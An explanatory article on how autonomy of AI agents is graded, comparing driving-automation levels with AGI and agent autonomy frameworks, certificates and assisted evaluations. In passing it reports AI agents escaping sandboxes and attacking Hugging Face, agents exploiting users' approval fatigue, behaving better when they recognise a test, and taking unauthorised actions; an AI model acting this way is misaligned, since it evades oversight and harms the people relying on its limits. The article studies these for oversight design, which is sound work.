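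No such scale exists yet. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies, and the closest runs from holding back to answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Their predictions improved when they used tendencies as well as abilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tendency to answer or hold back helped on benchmarks where half the questions could not be answered from the passage supplied. The battery, released in October, has 28 scales, including risk aversion, conformity and self-direction, but none is specifically about asking for help or stopping when told to.

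The new scales are also at an early stage. GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 test items, and a second model rated them without seeing the intended bands. The second model matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues say that this check does not estimate any AI system's tendencies. Each item offers three options, and the Mythos 5 replays give reason to doubt that an agent will act the way it answers.

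### When the user changes the task

GPT-4o rates the demands of a question from its text, before any model attempts it. This works because an exam question's demands are the same for everyone who answers it. However, the demands of an interactive job can change during the work.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a web page faster. If the agent asks where the delay is, the user says that one database query is slow, and the rest of the job demands reasoning at level 2. If it doesn't ask, it has to find the cause itself, which demands level 4. With the slope used earlier, an agent with a reasoning ability of 3 succeeds 82% of the time when it asks and 18% when it doesn't. An agent that asks in 70% of such jobs would therefore succeed in about 63% of them, while one with the same ability that asks in 20% would succeed in about 31%. Success also depends on the user, because if the user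 doesn't know where the delay is, the agent has to find it even if it asks.

A single demand rating for this job would therefore be wrong for at least some agents and users. Kalaitzidis mentions a tradition in psychology that treats competence as belonging to a person in a setting, and that description fits a coding agent working with a user better than it fits someone taking an exam. Zhou and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They think ordinary benchmarks must be fixed before interactive tests can improve.

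Evaluators could adapt the method by rating each step of a conversation afterwards, which might explain why a job failed but could not predict the result before the agent started. Or they could script the user's replies to each question the agent might ask and rate every branch in advance. They would then need to know how often the agent asks, which is an aspect of its exercised autonomy that no ability profile includes.

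## Levels of driving automation and their use for AI

Engineers were grading how people and machines share work long before coding agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) lists ten ways to divide decisions between the operator of a remote-controlled underwater vehicle and its computer. At level 1, the person does the whole job. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At level 6, it tells the operator before acting, with enough time to stop it, and at level 7, it tells the operator only after acting. At level 10, the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the operator.

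A single level of automation describes a system poorly when the system does one part of a job alone and hardly helps with another. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a company might let a coding agent read error logs and find the cause of a fault without supervision, but require approval for its choice of repair and have a programmer install the repair by hand. The agent's level of automation is high for the first two functions, intermediate for the third and lowest for the fourth, and an average would hide these differences.

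### Who drives, and who takes over

The best-known levels of automation are those for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, first issued its standard J3016 in 2014. Most of the literature discusses the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. It starts by defining the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. The task does not include choosing a destination or deciding when to travel.

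| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional automation | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited |
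| 4: High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the driver no longer steers but still has to supervise all the time. At Level 3 the person can stop supervising, but has to be ready to drive when the system asks or when something has obviously broken, such as the suspension. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to drive. If the system can't continue, it gets the car into what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and summoning help. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could, so it may still stop for a white-out snowstorm.

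The last column refers to the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as road types, speeds, weather, lighting and places. SAE International says that an accurate description of any system from Level 1 to Level 4 needs both the level and these conditions. It also admits that the standard combines two separate questions, who does the driving and where, into one set of levels for simplicity.

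### One car on two roads

Suppose a car has a Level 4 feature for motorways. While it is on, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and can sleep. If the person doesn't wake up when the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a safe stop. If they do, they take the wheel and continue on a country road, where the only help is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. That is a Level 1 feature, so the person now has to steer and watch the road.

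The car has the same sensors, computer and software on both roads. The level fell from 4 to 1 because a different feature was engaged, so calling it "a Level 4 car" is wrong for the second half of the trip. SAE International gives the example of a single vehicle with features at Levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, including a Level 4 feature that only parks the car.

A higher level doesn't mean greater skill either. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed routes with barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is far harder to build. SAE International therefore describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers only name different arrangements, as bus route numbers do, and it rules out fractional levels such as 2.5.

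The standard contains no test for determining a feature's level, and SAE International doubts that anyone could write a conclusive one. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends people to use the feature. A Level 4 feature in a prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, and a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still expected to take over. A J3016 level therefore describes how much autonomy the feature is granted, not how well the car drives or what the people in it actually do.

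### Counting takeovers in California

Regulators deciding whether to allow driverless cars on public roads need evidence of how well the cars drive. California required companies testing such cars to report each year how far they had driven and how many disengagements had occurred. A disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because the test driver needed to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by distance driven per disengagement.

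In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles compared with Waymo's one every 13,219. A year earlier, Baidu had reported one about every 200 miles. But Baidu drove only about 108,000 miles in California in 2019 and recorded six disengagements, while Waymo drove 1.45 million miles and recorded 110. With only six events, Baidu's true figure could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so the ranking meant very little.

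More miles would have reduced that problem, but not the effect of where companies drove. A car might need a takeover every 20,000 miles on motorways and every 1,000 miles in a city. A company that does 90% of its testing on motorways would then report one takeover about every 6,900 miles, while a company that tests an identical car but does 90% of its driving in the city would report one about every 1,100 miles. Comparing companies would require separate figures for each type of road, which the published totals did not provide.

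Companies also had to decide which takeovers to count. Apple recorded more than one per mile in the first half of 2018. From July it reported only those it considered important, and the reported rate fell to about one every 2,000 miles, mostly because of this change in counting.

Even a takeover that everyone agrees to count may not mean the car made a mistake. For its first report, which ran to November 2015, Google replayed 69 takeovers by its test drivers in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. In the other 56, the drivers had been cautious, as their job required. A company could have reported fewer takeovers by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening. In early 2020, both Waymo and its rival Cruise publicly called takeover figures a poor guide to how well their cars drove. The companies had an interest in saying so, but the objection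 is hard to answer.

The counts were still somewhat useful to a company comparing its car with last year's on the same roads, with the same instructions to drivers. Counts of how often programmers interrupt a coding agent have the same limits.

### The case against levels

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were already unhappy with levels before J3016. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. It argued that levels draw attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It wanted designers to state which decisions the person makes, which the machine makes, and how that division changes during a mission.

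Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) made a broader criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The first myth they list is that autonomy is a single dimension. They separate self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom from outside control. These are close to unaided capability and granted autonomy, so ranking machines by "autonomy" mixes the two.

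A machine that takes over part of a job usually changes the rest of the job too, though another of the myths is that it simply replaces the person in that part. Level 2 relieves the driver of steering but adds the task of supervising a machine that steers well nearly all the time, and people find it hard to stay attentive while doing this. Anyone who assumes that each level simply removes more human work will miss this added task.

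People misread the levels and treat the numbers as a ranking, whatever the standard says. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first Level 3 car had gone on sale in Europe. Some manufacturers advertise "L2+" systems, although J3016 has no such level. Kim and colleagues also looked at owners' manuals for several Level 2 systems and found that they used brand names such as Autopilot and ProPilot instead of levels. Their own main evidence is limited to a workshop with seven experts, but it agrees with the earlier studies they review.

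Defenders of levels have a good reply to critics who asked for predictions about the person and machine together. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that higher degrees of automation improved people's routine performance and reduced their workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. The risk was greatest once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A classification that predicts these effects is useful to a designer. *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (Endsley, 2018) adds that designers have to decide how much of each task to automate whether or not they call the result a level.

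The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The experiments dealt with defined tasks, and several separated the four functions, whereas the critics mainly objected to giving a whole system a single number. Kim and colleagues similarly want future schemes to separate what a system can do, and where, from what the person has to do. They suggest replacing numbers with names such as "supervised automation", but concede that proposing something clearly better than J3016 is far from easy.

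The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), published in September, keeps the level numbers but describes the levels more plainly. "Partial driving automation" has become driver support for steering and speed that requires continual supervision. This should help with the misunderstanding that worries Kim and colleagues most, though companies can still add a plus sign to a level in their marketing, as in "Level 2+".

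### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind used J3016 as a model for levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is much less well defined than driving, but it usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* argued that levels would make progress towards AGI easier to discuss, as the SAE levels had done for cars.

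They separate three properties. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The performance levels are:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
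- Superhuman: better than everyone.

A system can reach any of these levels either in a narrow set of tasks or across a wide range of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a superhuman narrow system. The chatbots of 2023 counted as "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays competently but did worse at most other things. The levels in *Levels of AGI* rank skill, whereas SAE International had expressly said that its own levels do not.

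Autonomy has a separate scale, from level 0, where a person works without AI, to level 5, where AI is an agent. At level 1 AI is a tool. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work only when a person calls on it. At level 3 it is a collaborator and works with the person as an equal. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work, while the person gives guidance or does smaller parts of the job. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people choose. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner taking a driving test will need a car that a person drives.

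Separating autonomy from capability improves on using a single scale for both. Feng and colleagues also separate the two, and define their levels of autonomy by the user's role.

However, the autonomy scale has no level for a badly behaved system that people have left unsupervised, which is the case a regulator most needs to describe. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous (level 5) AI acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. The unsupervised OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not meet that definition, but they did not fit any lower level either, because no person was leading, collaborating or giving guidance.

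A different weakness of the performance levels is that nobody can yet apply them with confidence. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, and they left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that any claim to beat the average person depends on which people, tasks and conditions the speaker has in mind, and asks who has the authority to certify such a claim or change the threshold, since a laboratory that writes the definition may profit from the verdict. This possible conflict of interest is a reason for outside checking, though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

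*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the 2023 levels as a first step and tries to supply what they lacked by proposing a list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It does so because existing tests cover too few of these abilities and compare AI with people too loosely. The list may well produce better evidence about performance and generality, but autonomy would still be a choice that somebody makes about a system.

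### Four dimensions for agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapted the driving levels to agents more directly. The "principal" in its scale is the person or group the agent works for, although it can also be another AI system.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
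| A.1: Restricted | Does a single automated task | Directly oversees the rest |
| A.2: Partial | Does a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3: Intermediate | Does most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: High | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it outside those circumstances |
| A.5: Full | Does all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

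They add three more scales. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to goals the agent sets for itself. Generality runs from one task, such as a single game, to everything people can do with their minds. They call the four grades together an agentic profile.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's efficacy by the size of its effects and which of three kinds of environment it acts in. A simulated environment is closed off and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world through people, for instance by giving advice. In a physical environment, it acts on objects directly. Agents that can only observe get E.0. For other agents, the grade rises by one with each step up in effect size and each step from simulated to mediated to physical. A robot with minor effects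 in the physical world therefore gets E.3, the same as an agent with nearly complete control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grades heuristics and say they need further work.

Their profile of a Waymo car is A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2, meaning high autonomy, large effects, complicated goals and a narrow range of tasks. ChatGPT-3.5, at A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3, is more general but can do much less by itself. A single score would hide this difference, and the two systems need different rules.

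The autonomy grades are harder to defend. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both graded A.3. AlphaGo chooses every move without help, but people start the games and deal with technical problems. Claude carries out long sequences of actions after a user gives it a task. A second assessor could reasonably put AlphaGo at A.4, since it does its whole job in certain circumstances. The scale has no rule for whether starting the game is part of that job. J3016 has such a rule for cars, which excludes choosing the destination from the driving task.

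### A coding agent on both scales

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows what the two frameworks can and can't capture. Suppose a programmer asks it to repair a fault. It reads the code, plans the repair, edits several files and runs the tests, but has to ask before it changes the live product. These grades are a judgement from the published definitions:

| Property | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
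|---|---|---|
| Skill | Emerging or Competent | No separate scale |
| Range of tasks | General | G.3, several different domains |
| Autonomy | 3 or 4, collaborator or expert | A.3, input on critical decisions |
| Effects on the world | No separate scale | About E.3 |
| Complexity of goals | No separate scale | GC.4, many subgoals |

The skill grade is uncertain because the best recent models do well on long software tasks but fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The grade depends on which tasks make up "most", and *Levels of AGI* doesn't settle that.

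Now the programmer changes one setting so that the agent can update the live product without asking. Its autonomy rises to A.4, at least for this kind of repair, and its effects on the world become more direct, but its skill and range of tasks stay the same. Both frameworks record the change in the right place, which no capability score would do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that a profile changes with an agent's tools and surroundings, so the label has to apply to this installation of Claude Code and not to the product in general.

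The efficacy grade is less satisfactory because it has no category for agents that act directly on computers. An agent that deletes a customer database does lasting damage with no person in between, so its environment is neither simulated nor mediated, but the agent hasn't touched a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet E.3 because they judged that it worked mainly through people and could sometimes act more directly. Coding agents in 2026 usually act directly on computers, so the matrix should have a column for this.

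In April 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same profile as the one in the table. All the growth in time horizons since then falls within GC.4, because the next grade requires an agent to generate its own goals without limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using task length as a rough measure of goal complexity, which would distinguish between agents that their levels group together. Coarse grades may be enough for deciding which rules apply to an agent, but they don't help reviewers notice that it has become much more capable since the last review.

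### What cars have and agents lack

J3016 works as well as it does because driving is a bounded task, so the standard can list the parts of the job and specify who does each. But a coding agent may start by writing code and go on to buy a service, write to a customer or choose which problem to solve first. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write of an agent doing "the majority of tasks", but the phrase has no fixed meaning until somebody lists the tasks.

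Agents also rarely come with stated operating conditions. Under J3016, Level 3 and Level 4 features should detect the limits of their operating conditions and refuse to work outside them. A developer could state similar conditions for a narrow agent, for example that it repairs reported faults in one project, only where automated tests exist, and without internet access. Such a list would be more informative than any level from 0 to 5. It is hard to see what the list would contain for a general assistant, which is marketed as able to take almost any request.

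After a failure, a car can usually stop at the side of the road, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had continued. The safe action for an agent therefore depends on the job, and somebody has to design it in advance. If a person is supposed to take over, they have to know that. *Defining AI Agents* cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to step in. Manufacturers of Level 3 cars have to plan for a warning and enough time for the driver to respond, but a programmer called back after an agent has worked for six hours may need most of an hour to find out what it did.

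Stated operating conditions also have to hold in practice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents confined to simulated environments may need only basic controls, but sandboxes failed to contain OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A car may not notice that it has reached the end of its permitted roads, but it doesn't look for ways to leave them. A description of an agent's operating conditions therefore needs evidence that the agent can't get out of them, and that evidence has to come from testing what the agent can do.

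## Five levels defined by the user's role

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent mainly by what it does, while Feng and colleagues grade it by what the user still has to do. As the agent's autonomy rises from level 1 to level 5, the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who can only watch. Feng and colleagues also propose ways to certify and test an agent's level, which the driving levels lack.

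The user is whoever made the original request, and that can be another AI agent. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. A level 4 agent may therefore get all its approvals from software. Anyone relying on a level as evidence of human oversight has to check whether the user is a person.

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues take one agent and one request through all five levels to show how far the level can vary while the agent's abilities stay the same. The agent can operate a computer through its screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

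At level 1, the user plans the work. The agent suggests searches when the user opens a browser, summarises a long report when they click a button, and suggests code while they analyse data. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user keeps the data analysis and assigns the reading to the agent, and both add their findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its work.

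At level 3, the agent leads. It asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and whether its sources look reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work directly or take over.

A level 4 agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It interrupts the user only for a password, an obstacle it can't get past or a decision that needs approval. Before it writes the report, it asks the user to confirm that a casual document with bullet points will do, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

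At level 5, the agent produces the whole report and works around any obstacle by itself. The user can read a log of its activity and use an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues also list the controls that a developer has to provide at each level, with examples from June 2025:

| Level and role | Required controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | User manages the plan and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot |
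| 2: Collaborator | Handover in both directions, shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3: Consultant | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4: Approver | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can change | Devin, a coding agent |
| 5: Observer | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

The controls are the most practical part of the framework, because a reviewer can check whether a product has a takeover button. The line between levels 3 and 4 is harder to apply because it depends on whether the agent asks an open question or a yes-or-no question, and many real questions do both. For example, "I'll use bullet points unless you'd prefer something else" could count as either.

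### How much of autonomy is design

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, and a weak one can work at level 5 on simple, well-defined jobs. In reply to Morris and colleagues, who had described greater capability as unlocking higher levels of autonomy, they argue that it makes agents more effective at every level.

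On this view, a higher level is not necessarily better. Someone learning a language may want a level 2 agent that leaves the translating to them, because they learn by doing it. Level 1 suits expert work where a mistake could have legal consequences, and level 4 suits work with many small, low-stakes decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for sealed-off environments and for work so complicated that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

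The claim is clearly right about the controls, because a better model doesn't add a takeover button or remove an approval step. But some of the behaviour that defines a level depends on the model. A level 3 agent has to consult its user at the right times, and a level 4 agent has to identify which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions for developers.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints from escalations. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, such as before an agent writes to an official record, and it happens regardless of how the agent assesses its work. An escalation is a pause that the agent chooses, for example because its instructions contradict each other. A developer can guarantee a checkpoint in software but can only train or instruct a model to escalate. Autonomy is therefore a design decision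 to the extent that it relies on checkpoints, but it also depends on the model's judgement when it relies on escalation.

The autonomy an agent exercises also depends on the user. A person who receives 50 requests for approval a day may stop reading them, and Feng and colleagues warn that a badly behaved agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved. An agent granted level 4 autonomy would then be exercising close to level 5.

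Safin and Balta adopt the five levels for use in regulated organisations but object to choosing an agent's autonomy without considering its agency. A person has fewer chances to catch mistakes by a more autonomous agent, so that agent should have less power to cause damage. They also divide agency into five levels, from summarising supplied text to taking actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries can run at the highest level of autonomy because it can't change any official record. One that files contracts needs a person to approve the filing.

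This is advice about which combinations are sensible, and developers can still build the others. It therefore qualifies the original claim without refuting it. Safin and Balta illustrate the trade-off with a sketch and assume no formal relationship, so developers can't use the sketch to calculate how much agency to remove for each added level of autonomy.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

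AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. Feng and colleagues criticise Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks for using thresholds that a model reaches only if it completes certain long tasks autonomously. Their hypothetical agent, which earns money once a user clicks "yes", would fall below such a threshold despite the risk.

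The criticism fits the wording of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, at the time. In the March 2025 version, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher (Anthropic, 2026). Such a threshold could have major consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in the first version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

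Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The threshold for AI research is now whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. A model that needs frequent approvals could still cross this line if people and the model together made progress twice as fast, so the objection about the click largely no longer applies.

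But it is still a yes-or-no threshold, and probably a harder one to test. Anthropic said in February that, even under the old policy, ruling out its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold.

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Google deems the risk acceptable if its assessment finds that a model reaches none of these levels. That rule has the pass-or-fail form that Feng and colleagues dislike, but Google also sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. For AI research, it may look at how much its models speed up its own work, which can include work that staff and models do together. Its misuse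 levels for weapons and cyberattacks concern a model assisting somebody, so the danger includes a person working with the model.

The criticism has therefore weakened considerably since 2025, but it still supports changing how companies report results. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts alone but in 60% after a few approvals, readers need both figures, not just a statement that the model stayed below the threshold.

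### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that outsiders can rely on a developer's choice of level. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. Other developers and their agents could read it before connecting to the certified agent.

The developer would first give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. The outside body, which might be a government institute, a company or a non-profit such as METR, would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a better agent or a better case.

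Suppose that a developer seeks a level 3 certificate for a coding agent. The hard part is showing that the agent operates "no higher" than level 3, because the tests have to show that it won't skip a consultation. An agent that fails to consult its user correctly in 1% of runs would still get through 300 test runs without a lapse about 5% of the time. At 10,000 jobs a day, that rate means 100 lapses a day. The agent might also behave better in a test because it recognises it as one. Checkpoints in the software would give the outside body much firmer evidence, provided that the agent can't get round them.

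A certificate would lapse when the developer changed the agent or its environment. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent should seek approval. The developer would then submit an updated agent and case, and minor changes would get a faster review. Deciding what is minor may be difficult. In Claude Code, one permission setting was enough to move the agent up a level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, and users can change such settings themselves.

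Feng and colleagues also hope certificates would help developers combine agents. They predict that a group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might hardly communicate and so be hard to steer. The first prediction is almost true by definition, and the second fits badly with OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which communicated heavily without any user.

### The assisted evaluation

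An outside body would need a test to check a developer's claim. Capability benchmarks won't do, because the same agent can work at any level. Reading the agent's code is cheap, but it doesn't show how the agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an assisted evaluation, in which a user stands by to help and records the help given:

1. The testers choose a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the mark, it is at level 5.
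2. If it doesn't, they run it again with a helper who can approve or reject its actions, as at level 4. If it still falls short, the helper also answers questions and gives advice, as at level 3. The help increases each round until the agent reaches the mark.
3. The testers read the helper's log and match the involvement it records to one of the five levels.

The result is the least help with which the agent does well enough. Suppose that a coding agent produces these results:

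| Help available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Approvals | 70% |
| Approvals and consultation | 84% |

With a pass mark of 80%, the agent fails the first two rounds and passes the third, so it is at level 3. With a pass mark of 70%, it passes in the second round and is at level 4. With a pass mark of 50%, it needs no help and is at level 5. The agent is the same each time, so a level means little unless the testers publish the pass mark with it. The right pass mark depends on the job. A company may accept 70% for first drafts of internal notes but not for changes to customers' accounts.

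The helper's skill matters too. Suppose that the figures above came from a programmer with a few years' experience, and that the testers repeat the evaluation with an expert and a beginner, keeping the pass mark at 80%:

| Helper | No help | Approvals | Consultation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 55% | 62% | 76% | 2 or lower |
| Experienced programmer | 55% | 70% | 84% | 3 |
| Expert | 55% | 81% | Not needed | 4 |

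An expert helper rejects more of the agent's bad ideas than a non-expert would, and each rejection makes the agent try something else. The agent then needs only approvals to succeed, so it is rated *more* autonomous because its helper is better. A developer who wants a high autonomy level has a reason to hire the best helpers available, even though most customers will not be experts.

Chance can also change the level. If the agent's true success rate with approvals is 70% and the pass mark is also 70%, it will reach the mark in a little over half of 100-task tests. When it falls short, the testers will go on to a third round and put it at level 3.

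Feng and colleagues write that the agent should reach the mark on "all main tasks", but don't say whether this means on average or on each kind of task. An agent that repairs faults alone but needs advice on databases might be at level 5 on the first reading and level 3 on the second. Testers should also use new helpers for each round or vary the order of the rounds, because a helper who has watched the agent fail the first round knows where it goes wrong.

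The full procedure takes up to five rounds, and the human helpers make it expensive. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect and moving up or down from there. That saves money but produces fewer success rates, and the success rates are more useful than the level. With all three figures from the first table, a company could apply its own pass mark and decide whether 14 more points were worth the time its staff would spend answering questions.

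### Design or capability

The test does not fit well with the idea that autonomy is a design choice, because the minimum help an agent needs depends on its capability. Suppose the developer of the coding agent installs a better model, which raises its success rate without help from 55% to 82%. With a pass mark of 80%, the agent moves from level 3 to level 5, even though it still asks for approval before every change to the live product.

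The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a developer removes every approval step from a poor agent, which makes it level 5 by design. Its test result is level 2, because it reaches the pass mark only when a helper does much of the work. A customer who saw "level 2" would expect to share control with the agent, but it would act alone and often fail.

Feng and colleagues could reply that the test is meant to measure the involvement an agent *requests*, and developers can shape when an agent asks. This would bring the test closer to the definition, but in their procedure the testers decide how much help to offer in each round, and an agent that never asks would have an empty log no matter how much help it needed.

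A better reply is that the test finds the highest level at which anyone should let an agent operate. If the coding agent reaches the pass mark only with consultation, that level is 3, and the developer may choose it or a lower one. This matches the definition of a certificate, which states a maximum level for a given model and set of tools. It also explains the upgrade, since a better model raises the maximum without requiring the developer to remove any approvals.

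The procedure works under this reading, but the test becomes a capability evaluation that measures what an agent can do with help from a certain kind of user. People can use the result to decide how much autonomy to grant, but it does not verify that the agent stays within its level. To verify that, an outside body would need a second test with jobs in which the agent should stop and ask, and would have to count how often it does so, whether or not it finishes the job.

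### Two studies that come close

No published study appears to have run the procedure. Two papers from 2026 gave agents different kinds of help on the same tasks, and one used human experts.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents on professional software, such as programs for design, mapping and statistics. For its experiment with helpers, it used tasks in the code editor VSCode. In one condition, an expert watched and could take control whenever the agent went wrong. In another, the agent could ask the expert to carry out a step. These are GPT-5's results on tasks that required a series of operations:

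| Condition | Success rate | Interventions per task | Expert's time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 26.7% | None | None |
| Agent can ask | 33.3% | 0.3 | 2.7 seconds |
| Expert can take over | 73.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 seconds |

With a pass mark of 70%, GPT-5 would be at level 2, because it needed a user who could take control. It failed most tasks alone but requested help only about once every three tasks, and on simpler tasks it never requested any. Judged by its requests alone, it would have looked nearly independent. The least help an agent needs can therefore differ widely from the help it requests, so testers have to report both.

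The percentages are consistent with a set of only 15 tasks. If so, asking for help gained GPT-5 just one extra success. The gain from takeovers is larger and harder to dismiss. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at knowing when to ask for help.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) was broader, with 397 tasks in six fields, but a language model played the user. Its levels rise with human involvement, so full automation is the first. On 115 coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded 39.1% of the time alone, 52.2% working with the user as an equal partner, and 63.5% when the user also volunteered information at a set point. An assisted evaluation with a pass mark of 50% would have stopped at the equal partnership.

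More help sometimes made results worse. The volunteered information led to success on 19 coding tasks that had failed under the equal partnership, but to failure on 6 that had succeeded. In airline customer service, GPT-4.1 did worse with a partner (9.7%) than alone (16.1%), though on only 31 tasks. The procedure assumes that success rises with each round. If it doesn't, an agent might pass with approvals but fail with consultation, and "the least help needed" would be a poor description of that agent.

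Some agents failed to make use of a partner. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, solved 1.7% of the coding tasks both alone and with a user as partner, although the user took about 41% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 failed every research task when a partner was available. It involved the partner very little and usually submitted its own proposal too early.

The kind of help the user gave also mattered. On 35 tasks with actions that required permission, GPT-4.1 took no unauthorised actions when the user could approve or veto its actions. When the user could only answer its questions, it stayed within its permissions on 51% of the tasks. An agent that needs only consultation to succeed may therefore still need approvals to be safe. This result supports Feng and colleagues' inclusion of approvals at level 3 as well as level 4.

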